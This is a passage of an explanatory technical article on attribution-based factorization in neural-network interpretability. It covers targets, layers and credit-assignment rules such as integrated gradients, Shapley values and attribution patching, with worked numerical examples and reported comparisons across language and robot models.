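# Attribution-based factorization: explaining a neural network's output by grouping what its components contributed

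## Activations, gradients and attributions, and what it means to factor them

Attribution-based factorization is a technique for explaining why a trained neural network gave a particular output. It assigns each internal part of the network a share of that output, positive or negative, and compresses the long list of shares into a few groups that a person can examine. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues proposed the idea in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) while discussing image classifiers. The technique belongs to interpretability research, the study of how networks get from an input to an output.

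Such techniques are needed because developers design a network's training process, which then sets a vast number of internal values that nobody chose by hand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse-engineering a network into three steps: break it into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. Attribution-based factorization is mainly a way to choose the parts. It groups pieces of the network that contribute to the output together.

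### Components and their activations

A neural network computes in layers. In a typical layer, each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, which are set during training and stay the same for every input. It then adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation, which varies with the input.

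Image networks run the same detectors at every position in a picture. Olah and colleagues therefore draw a layer as a three-dimensional block of numbers, with two axes for position and one for the detector, or channel. Each cell in the block is one neuron. A channel that responds to floppy ears, for example, has a separate activation for each position in a photograph.

Language models also have other parts, such as attention heads, which move information between the words of a text. "Component" covers all of these. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for anything from a single neuron to a whole layer or a subnetwork. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) instead splits the network's weights into pieces, on the grounds that a network's mechanisms do not in general correspond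 to its neurons, heads or layers.

### Activation times gradient

An explanation needs a target, which is the single number it explains. For an image classifier, the target might be the score for "Labrador retriever". *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied a network that plays the video game CoinRun. The target was the network's running estimate of its chance of finishing the level, discounted for time.

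The gradient of a component is the rate at which the target changes when the component's activation rises slightly and the rest of its layer stays fixed. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the gradients of every component in a layer in a single backward pass, so they take little compute even for very large layers.

The simplest attribution multiplies the two numbers:

attribution of component *i* = activation of *i* × gradient of *i*

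Suppose a layer has three units, A, B and C, and the target is twice B's activation plus five times C's. On some input the activations are 3, 1 and 0, so the target is 2.

| Unit | Activation | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 0 |

A is the most active unit, but the target does not depend on it. C has the steepest gradient, and raising its activation by 1 would add 5 to the target. On this input, C is off and adds nothing, so B alone produced the output. Ablation, which means removing a component or fixing it at a reference value to see how the output changes, agrees with the table. Setting A to zero leaves the target at 2, setting B to zero reduces it to 0, and C is already at zero.

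The agreement is exact because this target is a weighted sum. In a real network, the gradient changes as the activations change, so the product is only an estimate, and sometimes a bad one. Researchers often prefer rules such as integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a reference state to the actual activations.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the same distinction with two investments. Over ten years, one grows by a factor of 1.05 and the other by a factor of 10. These factors are the gradients, and an investor deciding where to put the next dollar should choose the second investment because its factor is larger. But if the investor had put $100,000 into the slow investment and $1,000 into the fast one, the final capital would be $115,000, of which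 $105,000 came from the slow one. (The paper prints the fast one's share as $1,000, but it should be $10,000 for the total to add up.) Ranking the investments by contribution therefore reverses their ranking by gradient. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a "local attribution" and the product of gradient and input a "global" one, and other authors also use "attribution" for raw gradients. It is clearer to keep "attribution" for the contribution alone.

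Researchers multiplied gradients by input values before they applied the same method to hidden layers. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, trace the practice to linear models, where people commonly debug a prediction by multiplying each coefficient by its input value. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) applied the product to the inputs of deep networks and interpreted it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if an input were set to zero. The same mathematics works for hidden components if one treats the chosen layer's activations as the input and everything after that layer as the network.

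Attributions of this kind are also additive, meaning that the attribution of a group of neurons is the sum of its members' attributions. This is why we can speak of a group's contribution.

### Why group components at all

One reason is the number of components. Olah and colleagues worked with GoogLeNet, an image classifier that is small by current standards, and found that the hundreds of channels in a layer could overwhelm a reader, even without looking at its tens of thousands of individual neurons. They thought it would take hours to go through the many channels that each affect the output slightly.

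Summing along an axis of the block shortens the list but discards too much information. Summing over positions gives one total per channel, so we can see that the floppy-ear detector mattered but not where in the picture. Summing over channels keeps the location but mixes together everything the network detected there. Opposite signs can also cancel. A channel that adds 4 to the target in one corner and subtracts 4 in another has a total of zero, the same as a channel that contributed nothing.

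The better reason for grouping components is that many of them, such as channels and positions, often rise and fall together, so little is lost by treating them as one. Single neurons can also be poor units of meaning. Olah and colleagues found some that respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars. Sharkey and colleagues report the same problem with attention heads, while whole layers are too coarse.

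This complaint about neurons is now less clear-cut. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about a hundred neurons were enough to control a language model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement, and they argued that neurons give as sparse a description as the learned alternatives. This supports using neurons as components, but it gives little reason not to group them. A hundred neurons are still a lot to examine, and in the same study, when the model had to name the capital of the state a city is in, small sets of neurons carried intermediate steps such as the one from city to state.

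### Factors and loadings

Matrix factorization is the standard tool for finding such groups. Flatten the block into a table *M* with a row for each position and a column for each channel. A factorization looks for two thinner tables whose product comes close to the original:

*M* ≈ *U Vᵀ*

Each column of *V* is a factor, a group of channels that each have a weight. The matching column of *U* holds the loadings, which give that factor's strength at every position. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) calls *U* the loading and *V* the dictionary.

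Suppose the table has three positions and three channels, with rows (2, 4, 0), (1, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 3). The second channel is always twice the first, so one factor, (1, 2, 0), can represent both, and a second factor, (0, 0, 1), covers the third channel. The loadings are (2, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 3), and multiplying the loadings by the factors reproduces the table exactly. Factoring saves no space in a table this small, but a table with 200 positions and 500 channels has 100,000 entries, while six factors and their loadings take only 4,200 numbers. Real tables do not factor exactly, so the algorithm searches for the factors that leave the smallest error, usually measured as the total squared difference.

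Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) adds the rule that no entry of *U* or *V* may be negative. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, each factor can then only add to the reconstruction, never cancel part of another, which makes the factors easier to interpret. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) places NMF between two older methods that solve versions of the same problem. K-means clustering assigns each row to exactly one group, while principal component analysis (PCA) uses nearly every factor in every row. NMF reconstructs the data less accurately than PCA, but people find its factors particularly easy to interpret, as Olah and colleagues also did.

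Classical NMF requires a table with no negative entries. ReLU activations meet this requirement, but the activations of many other networks do not. Attributions usually don't meet it even in a ReLU network, because a component that counts against the target has a negative attribution. Factoring attributions with NMF therefore usually requires handling the negative values first.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) arrives at groups by training a second, small network. Its encoder turns a vector of activations *h* into a much longer list *z* that is mostly zeros, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from that list. In the version that *Latent Terms* (2026) sets out, training minimizes

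‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

where *ĥ* is the rebuilt vector. The squared term penalizes poor reconstruction, the other penalizes the use of many entries at once, and λ sets the exchange rate between them. Each entry of the learned dictionary is a feature, and researchers treat features as components with activations, gradients and attributions of their own. The appeal over NMF is capacity. Sharkey and colleagues point out that classical methods cannot find more directions than a layer has dimensions, while on the superposition hypothesis networks pack in more features than that, each active only rarely. An SAE's dictionary can be as long as its designer likes.

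### The proposal of 2018

A factorization algorithm works on whatever table its user supplies, so the choice of table determines which information the groups preserve. Olah and colleagues concluded that the factorization should describe the activations to show what a network detected, the gradients to show what would change its behaviour, and the attributions to show what caused its present behaviour. In the three-unit layer, the activations would draw attention to A, the gradients to C, and the attributions to B.

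They added that a factorization could balance the three goals. It might penalize errors in all three tables but give the most weight to the attributions, so that the groups account for the output and still reflect what the network detected. They also noted that standard software minimizes squared error on the one matrix it is given, so other objectives require custom tools or a clever way of transforming the matrix beforehand.

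The article proposed factoring attributions but did not demonstrate it. The figure that accompanies the proposal shows activations factored with NMF, separately for each image. A footnote on making the groups of one layer compatible with those of another does use attribution, but to split up the entries of an activation matrix before factoring it. Hilton and colleagues factored attributions two years later, on their CoinRun network.

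### What "cause" means

Attribution supports claims about "what caused the present behaviour" only in a narrow sense. Such claims describe what a component contributed to a particular output on a particular input, relative to a stated baseline.

Attribution needs a baseline because identifying a cause involves a comparison. Sundararajan and colleagues observe that when people call something a cause, they at least implicitly consider what would have happened without it. For an image classifier, the baseline is usually a black image. For a hidden layer, it is often all zeros, and activation times gradient uses this baseline implicitly. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) formulates the product as an explanation of the difference between the output at the actual values and the output at zero.

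Attributions depend on the baseline. Units A, B and C have activations of 3, 1 and 0, and they can be compared with a reference state in which all three are 1. The target would be 7 in that state, so the attributions must explain a drop of 5. Each unit's share is its distance from the reference times its gradient, which gives 0 for A, 0 for B and −5 for C. C accounts for the whole drop because it is inactive here but active in the reference state. Both this result and the earlier one are valid, but each explains the change from its own baseline, so an attribution is incomplete unless its baseline is stated.

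"Cause" here refers to what a component contributes to the target on a given input, not to why training produced that component. Zhang and colleagues separate three kinds of attribution that share much of their mathematics: to input features, to training examples, and to components of the trained model. The factorization of attributions uses only the third kind. It can show that B supplied all of the target on one input, though B may supply none of it on the next. Explaining why the network has a unit like B at all would require going back to the training data, for instance by deleting examples, retraining, and comparing the two networks.

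## Measuring what each component contributed to an output

A factorization only regroups the numbers it receives, so it can't recover a contribution that the measurement missed. To measure contributions, the researcher first picks a number to explain and a layer to credit for it, then picks a rule for dividing the credit. The choice of rule can greatly affect the result. For one function of just two variables, some rules give each variable half the credit, while others give neither variable any.

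### Choosing the target

The last layer of a classifier produces a raw score, or logit, for every class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

*pᵢ* = exp(*sᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*sⱼ*)

The target can be any single number computed from the scores. The simplest is the score of one class. Others are the difference between two scores, the probability of a class, the loss −log *p* for the correct class (which training reduces), and the entropy −Σ *p* log *p*, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes.

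These targets behave very differently once the network is confident. For a network with two classes, the table shows how fast each target changes as the score of class 1 rises, when class 1 leads by 1 point and when it leads by 7.

| Target | Lead of 1 (*p*₁ = 0.731) | Lead of 7 (*p*₁ = 0.9991) |
|---|---|---|
| Score *s*₁ | 1 | 1 |
| Difference *s*₁ − *s*₂ | 1 | 1 |
| Probability *p*₁ | 0.197 | 0.0009 |
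| Loss −log *p*₁ | −0.269 | −0.0009 |
| Entropy | −0.197 | −0.0064 |

At a lead of 7, the probability is saturated, with almost no room left to rise, so its gradient is tiny. The loss is almost zero and nearly flat for the same reason. The entropy is also nearly flat there, and it is flat when the two classes tie because it reaches its maximum at a tie.

The chain rule carries this shrinkage back to every component in the network. With two classes, the gradient of the probability with respect to any component is *p*(1 − *p*) times the gradient of the score difference. (With more classes, the same holds for the difference between the chosen score and a weighted average of the other scores.) For a single input, every component's gradient shrinks by the same factor, so the components' ranking stays the same. But the factor differs between inputs, which matters when a researcher pools many of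 them into one table. It is about 200 times smaller for a prediction made with 99.9% confidence than for one made with 73% confidence, so an algorithm that minimizes squared error will nearly ignore the more confident prediction.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, avoids the problem by defining the target for a classifier as the score before the softmax. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) makes the same choice for language models, and adds that any error introduced at the softmax would spread back through the whole network. It also acknowledges that a component can make a word more likely by lowering the scores of competing words, and that a target consisting of one word's score gives the component no credit for this.

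Using the difference between two class scores partly fixes this, because a component now gets credit for lowering the named rival's score. The subtraction also cancels any contribution the two classes share. If a fur detector adds 3 to the scores for both "Labrador retriever" and "golden retriever", its contribution to the difference is zero. The difference is therefore a good choice for explaining why the network scored one breed above the other, but a poor one for explaining why it classified the image as a dog at all.

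The loss is still a useful target when the output is not a choice among classes. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied two models that steer a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. Their target was the squared difference between the predicted movement and the one in a recorded demonstration. Signs reverse with this target, because a positive contribution makes the output worse. Its gradients also shrink as the difference approaches zero, so they are smallest on the inputs where the model does best.

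Each input should have only one target, whatever that target is. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* attributed all 1,000 class scores to each position in a layer, and needed dimensionality reduction to draw the result. Without summing over channels, the array would be much larger, since a layer with 200 positions and 500 channels has 100,000 contributions to one score and 100 million to 1,000 scores. The array would also have three axes (position, channel and class), while ordinary matrix factorization needs a table with two. Methods for three-way arrays exist, but they would give every group a third list of weights to interpret. Computing the array is also slow, because each backward pass yields the gradients of only one number.

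Each input has one target, but the target can differ between inputs. For example, a researcher can explain the score of whichever class the network ranked highest on each image, and the result is still a table.

### Choosing the layer

Let *h* be the activations of the chosen layer and *F* be everything after it, so that *F*(*h*) is the target. In an image classifier, early layers detect edges, and later ones detect shapes and parts of objects. Close to the output, *F* is short and contributions are easier to measure accurately, but the explanation may tell us little, such as that a unit that detects Labradors contributed to the Labrador score. Middle layers are often a reasonable compromise.

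The components should come from one layer, because contributions from different layers overlap. Suppose unit A feeds only unit B, and B alone feeds the target. Each accounts for the entire target, so adding their contributions would count it twice.

In transformers, the networks behind current language models, it is less obvious what a complete layer is. Each attention head and each block of neurons adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, which passes from the bottom of the network to the top. The heads at one depth are not a complete layer because the residual stream also carries information past them. Their contributions therefore need not add up to the target, but the contributions of the whole residual stream at that depth can.

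### Four rules for dividing the credit

Activation times gradient is the cheapest general rule. With a baseline *h′* other than zero, it multiplies each component's distance from the baseline by the gradient at the actual activations:

(*hᵢ* − *h′ᵢ*) × ∂*F*/∂*hᵢ*(*h*)

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* used this rule throughout, but had to correct the gradients first. GoogLeNet's max-pooling steps pass on only the largest value in each small patch, so that value receives the whole gradient, which produces a noisy checkerboard pattern. For attributions to positions, the article divided each gradient among the values in a patch in proportion to their size, and cancelled the remaining pattern.

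Single ablation runs the network again with one component at its baseline value and records the drop in the target:

*F*(*h*) − *F*(*h* with *hᵢ* replaced by *h′ᵢ*)

This is a real intervention, so it involves no approximation. It measures the effect of removing one component while all the others stay in place.

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a payoff among players. Start with every component at its baseline, switch the components to their actual values one at a time, and record how much the target changes at each switch. A component's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. For *n* components,

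*φᵢ* = Σ_S [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *F*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *F*(*S*) ]

where *S* runs over every set of components that leaves out *i*, and *F*(*S*) is the target when only the members of *S* have their actual values. Setting the absent components to a fixed baseline is itself a choice. Sarpong and Commey list two alternatives: averaging over many baselines, and averaging over the values that the absent components tend to take given the ones present.

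Integrated gradients also starts from the baseline, but moves all the components together in a straight line and averages the gradient along the way:

IG*ᵢ* = (*hᵢ* − *h′ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*/∂*hᵢ*(*h′* + α(*h* − *h′*)) dα

These attributions always satisfy completeness, meaning that they add up to *F*(*h*) − *F*(*h′*). The proof is short. Define *g*(α) = *F*(*h′* + α(*h* − *h′*)), the value of the target at a fraction α of the way along the line. By the chain rule,

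*g′*(α) = Σᵢ (*hᵢ* − *h′ᵢ*) × ∂*F*/∂*hᵢ*(*h′* + α(*h* − *h′*))

Integrating the right side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the attributions. Integrating the left side gives *g*(1) − *g*(0), which is *F*(*h*) − *F*(*h′*). Sundararajan and colleagues note that *F* needs to be differentiable only almost everywhere, so the result still holds for ReLU networks, despite their kinks.

In practice, software replaces the integral with an average over *m* points:

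IG*ᵢ* ≈ (*hᵢ* − *h′ᵢ*) × (1/*m*) Σₖ ∂*F*/∂*hᵢ*(*h′* + ((*k* − ½)/*m*)(*h* − *h′*)), for *k* = 1, …, *m*

Completeness provides a check. If the attributions do not add up to the change in the target, *m* is too small or the points are in the wrong places. A correct sum does not show that each attribution is correct, since errors can cancel.

### An example where the rules disagree

For example, a layer might have two units, with activations *h*₁ and *h*₂, and the target *F* = min(*h*₁ + *h*₂, 1), which is their sum capped at 1. If both activations are 1 and the baseline is zero, the rise to explain is 1, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual activations.

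| Rule | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

At (1, 1) the activations add up to 2, well above the cap, so slightly changing either unit would not affect the target, and both gradients are zero.

Ablating either unit alone gives a score of 0 because the remaining unit is enough to reach the cap, so *F*(0, 1) = *F*(1, 0) = 1. Removing both units drops the target to 0, which gives a joint ablation score of 1. The single scores sum to 0, so the contribution of a group cannot be calculated by adding its units' ablation scores.

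For integrated gradients, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) reaches the cap halfway. Both gradients are 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so each averages 0.5. Sampling the gradients at the midpoints of ten equal steps gives exactly this result. Sampling at α = 0.1, 0.2, …, 1 would give 0.4 each if the software reports a gradient of zero at the kink, so they would sum to 0.8 instead of 1.

A Shapley value averages a unit's contribution over the two orders in which the units can be switched on. The first unit raises the target from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each unit averages 0.5. With only two units, 0.5 is also the average of the results of two experiments, though it doesn't predict either result. Removing a unit when both are on changes the target by 0, so the unit isn't necessary. Switching it on when both are off changes the target by 1, so it is sufficient.

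The zeros are the worse failure for a factorization, because no algorithm can recover the missing contributions from a table where activation times gradient has given both units zero. Integrated gradients and Shapley values give the two units equal, nonzero contributions. But a contribution of 0.5 is only a share of the total. To find out how removing a unit changes the output, a researcher has to remove it and run the network again.

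The disagreement comes from the cap, a fixed constant in the network. In a network with only ReLU layers and no such constants (biases), doubling every activation in the chosen layer doubles the target. The gradient then stays the same along the line from zero, so activation times gradient equals integrated gradients. Real networks contain biases and other operations that break this scaling.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also give different answers. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(*x*₁, *x*₂) as the inputs move from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated gradients follows the straight line between these points, where *x*₁ is always the smaller value, so *x*₁ gets all of the credit. Shapley values give each variable half, because the minimum rises only after both have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

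### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation works backward from the output without using an ordinary gradient. The output unit starts with a relevance equal to the target. The method then divides each unit's relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to how much each added to that unit's activation. If a unit with relevance 10 received 4 from one input and 1 from another, those inputs get relevance 8 and 2. Ideally, total relevance stays the same at every layer. The process can stop at any layer of interest.

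*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) writes the result as an activation times a "propagation coefficient", which replaces the gradient. The rules for computing the coefficient depend on the type of layer. For a smooth activation function, the usual rule uses the ratio of output to input instead of the slope at the current point. In the two-unit example, the cap turns an input of 2 into an output of 1, so the ratio is one half and each unit gets 0.5. The true slope would have given each unit 0.

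However, the answer depends on how the network computes the function. A network could also compute the same target as 1 − ReLU(1 − *h*₁ − *h*₂). At (1, 1) the ReLU outputs 0, so all the relevance goes to the constant 1 and none to either unit. Sundararajan and colleagues regard this as a basic defect because they hold that two networks that always produce identical outputs should have identical attributions. This objection matters less to someone studying how a single network works. Even so, researchers have to choose suitable rules for every new architecture, a limitation that Jafari and colleagues acknowledge.

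### The objection from baselines and paths

Even the rules that satisfy completeness depend on choices that the network does not determine. One is the baseline, as we saw in the layer with units A, B and C. Another is the path. In the two-unit example, if we start from zero but raise unit 1 all the way before unit 2, unit 1 gets all the credit. Raising unit 2 first also satisfies completeness, but it gives unit 2 all the credit.

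A critic could conclude that attributions reflect the chosen method more than the network. Attribution methods also disagree beyond toy functions. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* raises the problem of path dependence but gives two reasons to doubt that it is the dominant problem. The mapping between adjacent layers is essentially linear, and a linear function has the same gradient everywhere, so every path gives the same result. For layers further apart, the article reports that attributions from high-level features to the output were much more consistent than attributions from the input pixels.

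This is good advice about which layer to choose, but the claim about distant layers is based on experience, not measurement. The advice also doesn't address baselines, which affect the result even when the target is linear, as it is for the three-unit layer. Choosing a late layer also does not help if the target itself saturates, as it does in the example, where the cap comes immediately after the two units, just as a softmax comes immediately after the scores.

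Two principled arguments support the straight path. Sundararajan and colleagues show that it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable components equally. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, gives an argument for hidden layers in *Interpretability*, a post on why it uses integrated gradients. A layer's activations form a vector, which we can describe with any set of axes. If we rotate the axes until one of them points along the vector, that axis should get all the credit, because the activation along every other axis is zero. The straight line from zero meets this requirement, and the post sketches a proof that no other path does. This matters for factorization because its groups are themselves new directions in the same space.

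The straight line has a drawback of its own, since halfway along it the layer may be in a state that no real input would produce. *Conductance*, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, introduced, follows the line between a baseline input and the actual input instead. As a black image brightens into the real one, the hidden activations trace a curve, and the conductance of unit *j* adds up its contributions along that curve:

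∫₀¹ ∂*F*/∂*hⱼ* × (d*hⱼ*/dα) dα

The network reaches every state on the curve for some image, even if that image is unnaturally dark. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance (2018)* showed that conductance is integrated gradients applied to the hidden layer along this curve. The total conductance over any single hidden layer equals the change in the output.

The baseline is harder to choose. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that gives a target near zero, so that the attributions divide up the output itself. The average activation is another candidate, but Apollo Research points out that feeding one layer's average activations into the next layer does not generally produce that layer's average. Their post leaves the choice of baseline open. Researchers can also average the attributions over several baselines. *Integrated Gradient Correlation (2024)*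 explains that the attributions then add up to the output minus the average baseline output.

A commenter on Apollo Research's post rejected completeness altogether, arguing that nobody needs it and that no sensible method delivers it. A reply argued that attributions without any bound hardly count as attributions. Completeness has a practical use in factorization because it lets us call a group's total a share of the target. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they ask researchers to report the baseline, path and other choices alongside the result.

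### Attribution in language models

A language model's residual stream offers a very cheap kind of attribution. At the end of the network, the model rescales the stream and compares it with a fixed vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The token's score is the dot product of the two. Since the stream is a sum of everything that the heads and neurons added to it, the score is a sum as well. Once we hold the rescaling fixed, each component's share is

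(output of the component · vector for the token) / scale

Researchers call this direct logit attribution. If a head adds (2, 1) to the stream, the vector for "Paris" is (3, −1) and the scale is 1, the head contributes 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5 to the score of "Paris". Replacing the "Paris" vector with the difference between two tokens' vectors gives the head's contribution to the difference between their scores.

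Jantsch and colleagues explain that direct logit attribution leaves out everything a component does through later layers. For example, an early head may copy a name to the position where a later head uses it, but the calculation doesn't count this contribution. The method is therefore least informative in early layers.

*Activation patching* captures both direct and indirect effects. It requires a second prompt that differs from the first in a controlled way. A common test, indirect object identification, uses prompts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the shop. Mary gave a drink to", where the next word should be "John". In the second prompt, the two names switch roles. The researcher runs the first prompt again, replaces one component's activation with its value from the second prompt, and records the change in the target, which is usually the difference between the two names' scores.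 This is single ablation with a baseline taken from another prompt, and it requires a separate forward pass for each component.

*Attribution patching*, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all these changes at once:

(activation on second prompt − activation on first prompt) · gradient on first prompt

This is activation times gradient with the other prompt as the baseline and the sign reversed, so it has the same problem with saturation. The estimates also depend on which run supplies the gradient. In the two-unit example, suppose the first prompt gives (1, 1) and the second gives (0, 0). With the gradient at (1, 1), both estimates are zero, which is the correct effect of removing one unit. With the gradient at (0, 0), the estimated effect of switching on either unit is 1, which is also correct. Wulff and Cangelosi used the second arrangement, taking gradients from the run with the altered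 instruction, while Jafari and colleagues used the first.

Jafari and colleagues introduced *relevance patching*, which keeps the difference in activations but replaces the gradient with the coefficient from relevance propagation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us? (2026)* describes it as taking the gradient through a replacement model that computes the same values in the forward pass but follows different rules in the backward pass.

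*Layer-wise target propagation*, from Jantsch and colleagues, extends direct logit attribution to indirect effects. It carries the chosen token's vector backward through a linear simplification of the network, in which quantities such as the attention weights stay at their recorded values. This produces an adjusted target vector at each earlier point in the stream. A component's contribution is the dot product of its output with the adjusted vector at that point. The method needs only one prompt.

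### How well the fast estimates match real interventions

Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and relevance patching with activation patching in eight language models, using 100 pairs of prompts from the names test. The table below covers four of the models. Each cell gives the correlation with activation patching, first for attribution patching and then for relevance patching. A correlation of 1 would mean the estimates rise and fall exactly in step with the real effects. "Neuron blocks" are the layers of ordinary neurons between attention layers.

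| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Neuron blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

Attribution patching did well on attention outputs in most models but was useless on the neuron blocks of GPT-2 Large. Relevance patching did better in every comparison except on the attention outputs of GPT-2 Small. Nanda attributes the poor results in the residual stream to its large activations and the non-linear rescaling steps, which make a linear estimate very inaccurate.

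The most worrying result is in the last row, where relevance patching scored only 0.55 to 0.62 on Qwen2-7B. This was the largest model tested, though it is small by current standards. On Qwen2-0.5B, a smaller model from the same family, relevance patching scored 0.92 to 0.98. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to assume that accuracy on small models carries over to large ones.

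Jantsch and colleagues tested target propagation on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scoring all 1,024 attention heads on 200 examples of the names test. The scores had a correlation of 0.80 with those from activation patching, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39. They attribute this to the roughly 900 heads with almost no effect, whose order is mostly noise. Among the heads that mattered, the rank correlation was 0.905 and the two methods agreed on every sign. This is encouraging for factorization, because tiny entries have little effect on an algorithm that minimizes squared error.

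In another of their experiments, attribution methods did not always beat a simpler ranking. They removed and restored components in order of rank and scored how quickly the model's probability for the correct word fell and recovered. On the names test, ranking attention heads by the size of their activations scored 92.9, against 86.9 for target propagation and 84.4 for attribution patching. On a test of factual recall, target propagation led with 123.5, against 92.8 for activation size and 81.4 for attribution patching. Scores can exceed 100 because restoring only some of the components can make the correct word more likely than it was in the full model. A ranking that takes more computation is therefore worth comparing with a simple one such as activation size.

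Attribution patching can give badly wrong estimates without warning, as tests on two robot models show. Wulff and Cangelosi changed the models' instructions, for example by swapping "left" for "right", and compared attribution patching with activation patching layer by layer. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 in π0.5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When they reversed directions in the instruction, the estimates for several layers of π0.5 were near zero or slightly positive, while the real effects were strongly negative. Wulff and Cangelosi suspect a threshold or saturation effect. Their squared-error target may also have contributed, since it is curved even where the network is linear, but they did not test another target.

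Integrated gradients has had less direct testing of this kind. Jafari and colleagues compared it with relevance patching on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small language model, using features from sparse autoencoders as components. They kept the highest-scoring features and measured how much of the model's performance remained. Integrated gradients with ten steps and relevance patching did about equally well. This shows that both methods find important features, but not how closely their scores match the size of each feature's real effect. Sarpong and Commey list variants of integrated gradients that change the path, such as gradually sharpening a blurred image or adapting the path to the input.

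Given this record, trusting a fast estimate in a new network without checking it would be unwise. Running real interventions on a random sample of components, including some with low estimated contributions, takes little compute and would have exposed the failure in π0.5 immediately.

### What each rule costs

The table gives the number of passes through the network for one input and one target. Here *n* is the number of components and, for integrated gradients, *m* is the number of points on the path.

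| Rule | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | 1 | 0 |
| Activation times gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Relevance propagation, target propagation | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution patching, relevance patching | 2 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | about *m* | *m* |
| Single ablation, activation patching | about *n* | 0 |
| Shapley values, exact | 2ⁿ | 0 |
| Shapley values, from *k* random orders | about *k* × *n* | 0 |

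Sundararajan and colleagues estimate that integrated gradients takes 20 to 300 steps, though Jafari and colleagues used ten. Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for any realistic layer, since even 30 components would require about a billion forward passes.

The gap in running time between methods grows with the number of components. Jantsch and colleagues report that on short factual prompts, target propagation took 5 seconds and activation patching took 15. On long passages, where each token position adds more components, target propagation took 129 seconds and activation patching took 5,371.

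Integrated gradients takes less compute than ablation when measuring many components at once, as a factorization requires. To fill a table for 5,000 inputs and 500 channels, ten-step integrated gradients takes about 50,000 forward and 50,000 backward passes, while ablating one channel at a time takes about 2.5 million forward passes. For a single component, ablation takes less compute because it needs only one forward pass per input, while integrated gradients still needs all its steps.

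## Choosing whether to factor activations, gradients or attributions

One forward and one backward pass per input produce three tables for the same layer: the activations, the gradients, and their products, the attributions. Getting all three takes almost no extra compute. But the choice of which to factor affects the result, because a factorization with a few factors keeps only the largest patterns in its table, and a pattern that is large in one table can be missing from another.

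### Four inputs, three tables

Consider a layer with three components and the target 3*h*₂ − 2*h*₃. The analyst has run four inputs through the network.

| Input | Activations | Gradients | Attributions | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 2, 0 | 0, 3, −2 | 0, 6, 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 4, 1, 0 | 0, 3, −2 | 0, 3, 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 4, 0, 2 | 0, 3, −2 | 0, 0, −4 | −4 |
| 4 | 4, 0, 1 | 0, 3, −2 | 0, 0, −2 | −2 |

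The first component is the most active on every input, but the target does not depend on it. The second raises the output on inputs 1 and 2, and the third lowers it on inputs 3 and 4.

The squares of the activations add up to 74, and *h*₁ alone accounts for 64 of that. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the factors that leave the smallest squared error when entries may have any sign. Its best single factor is about (0.97, 0.18, 0.18), with loadings of 4.23, 4.05, 4.23 and 4.05, and captures 68.5 of the 74, or about 93%. NMF would give the same factor, since none of these numbers is negative.

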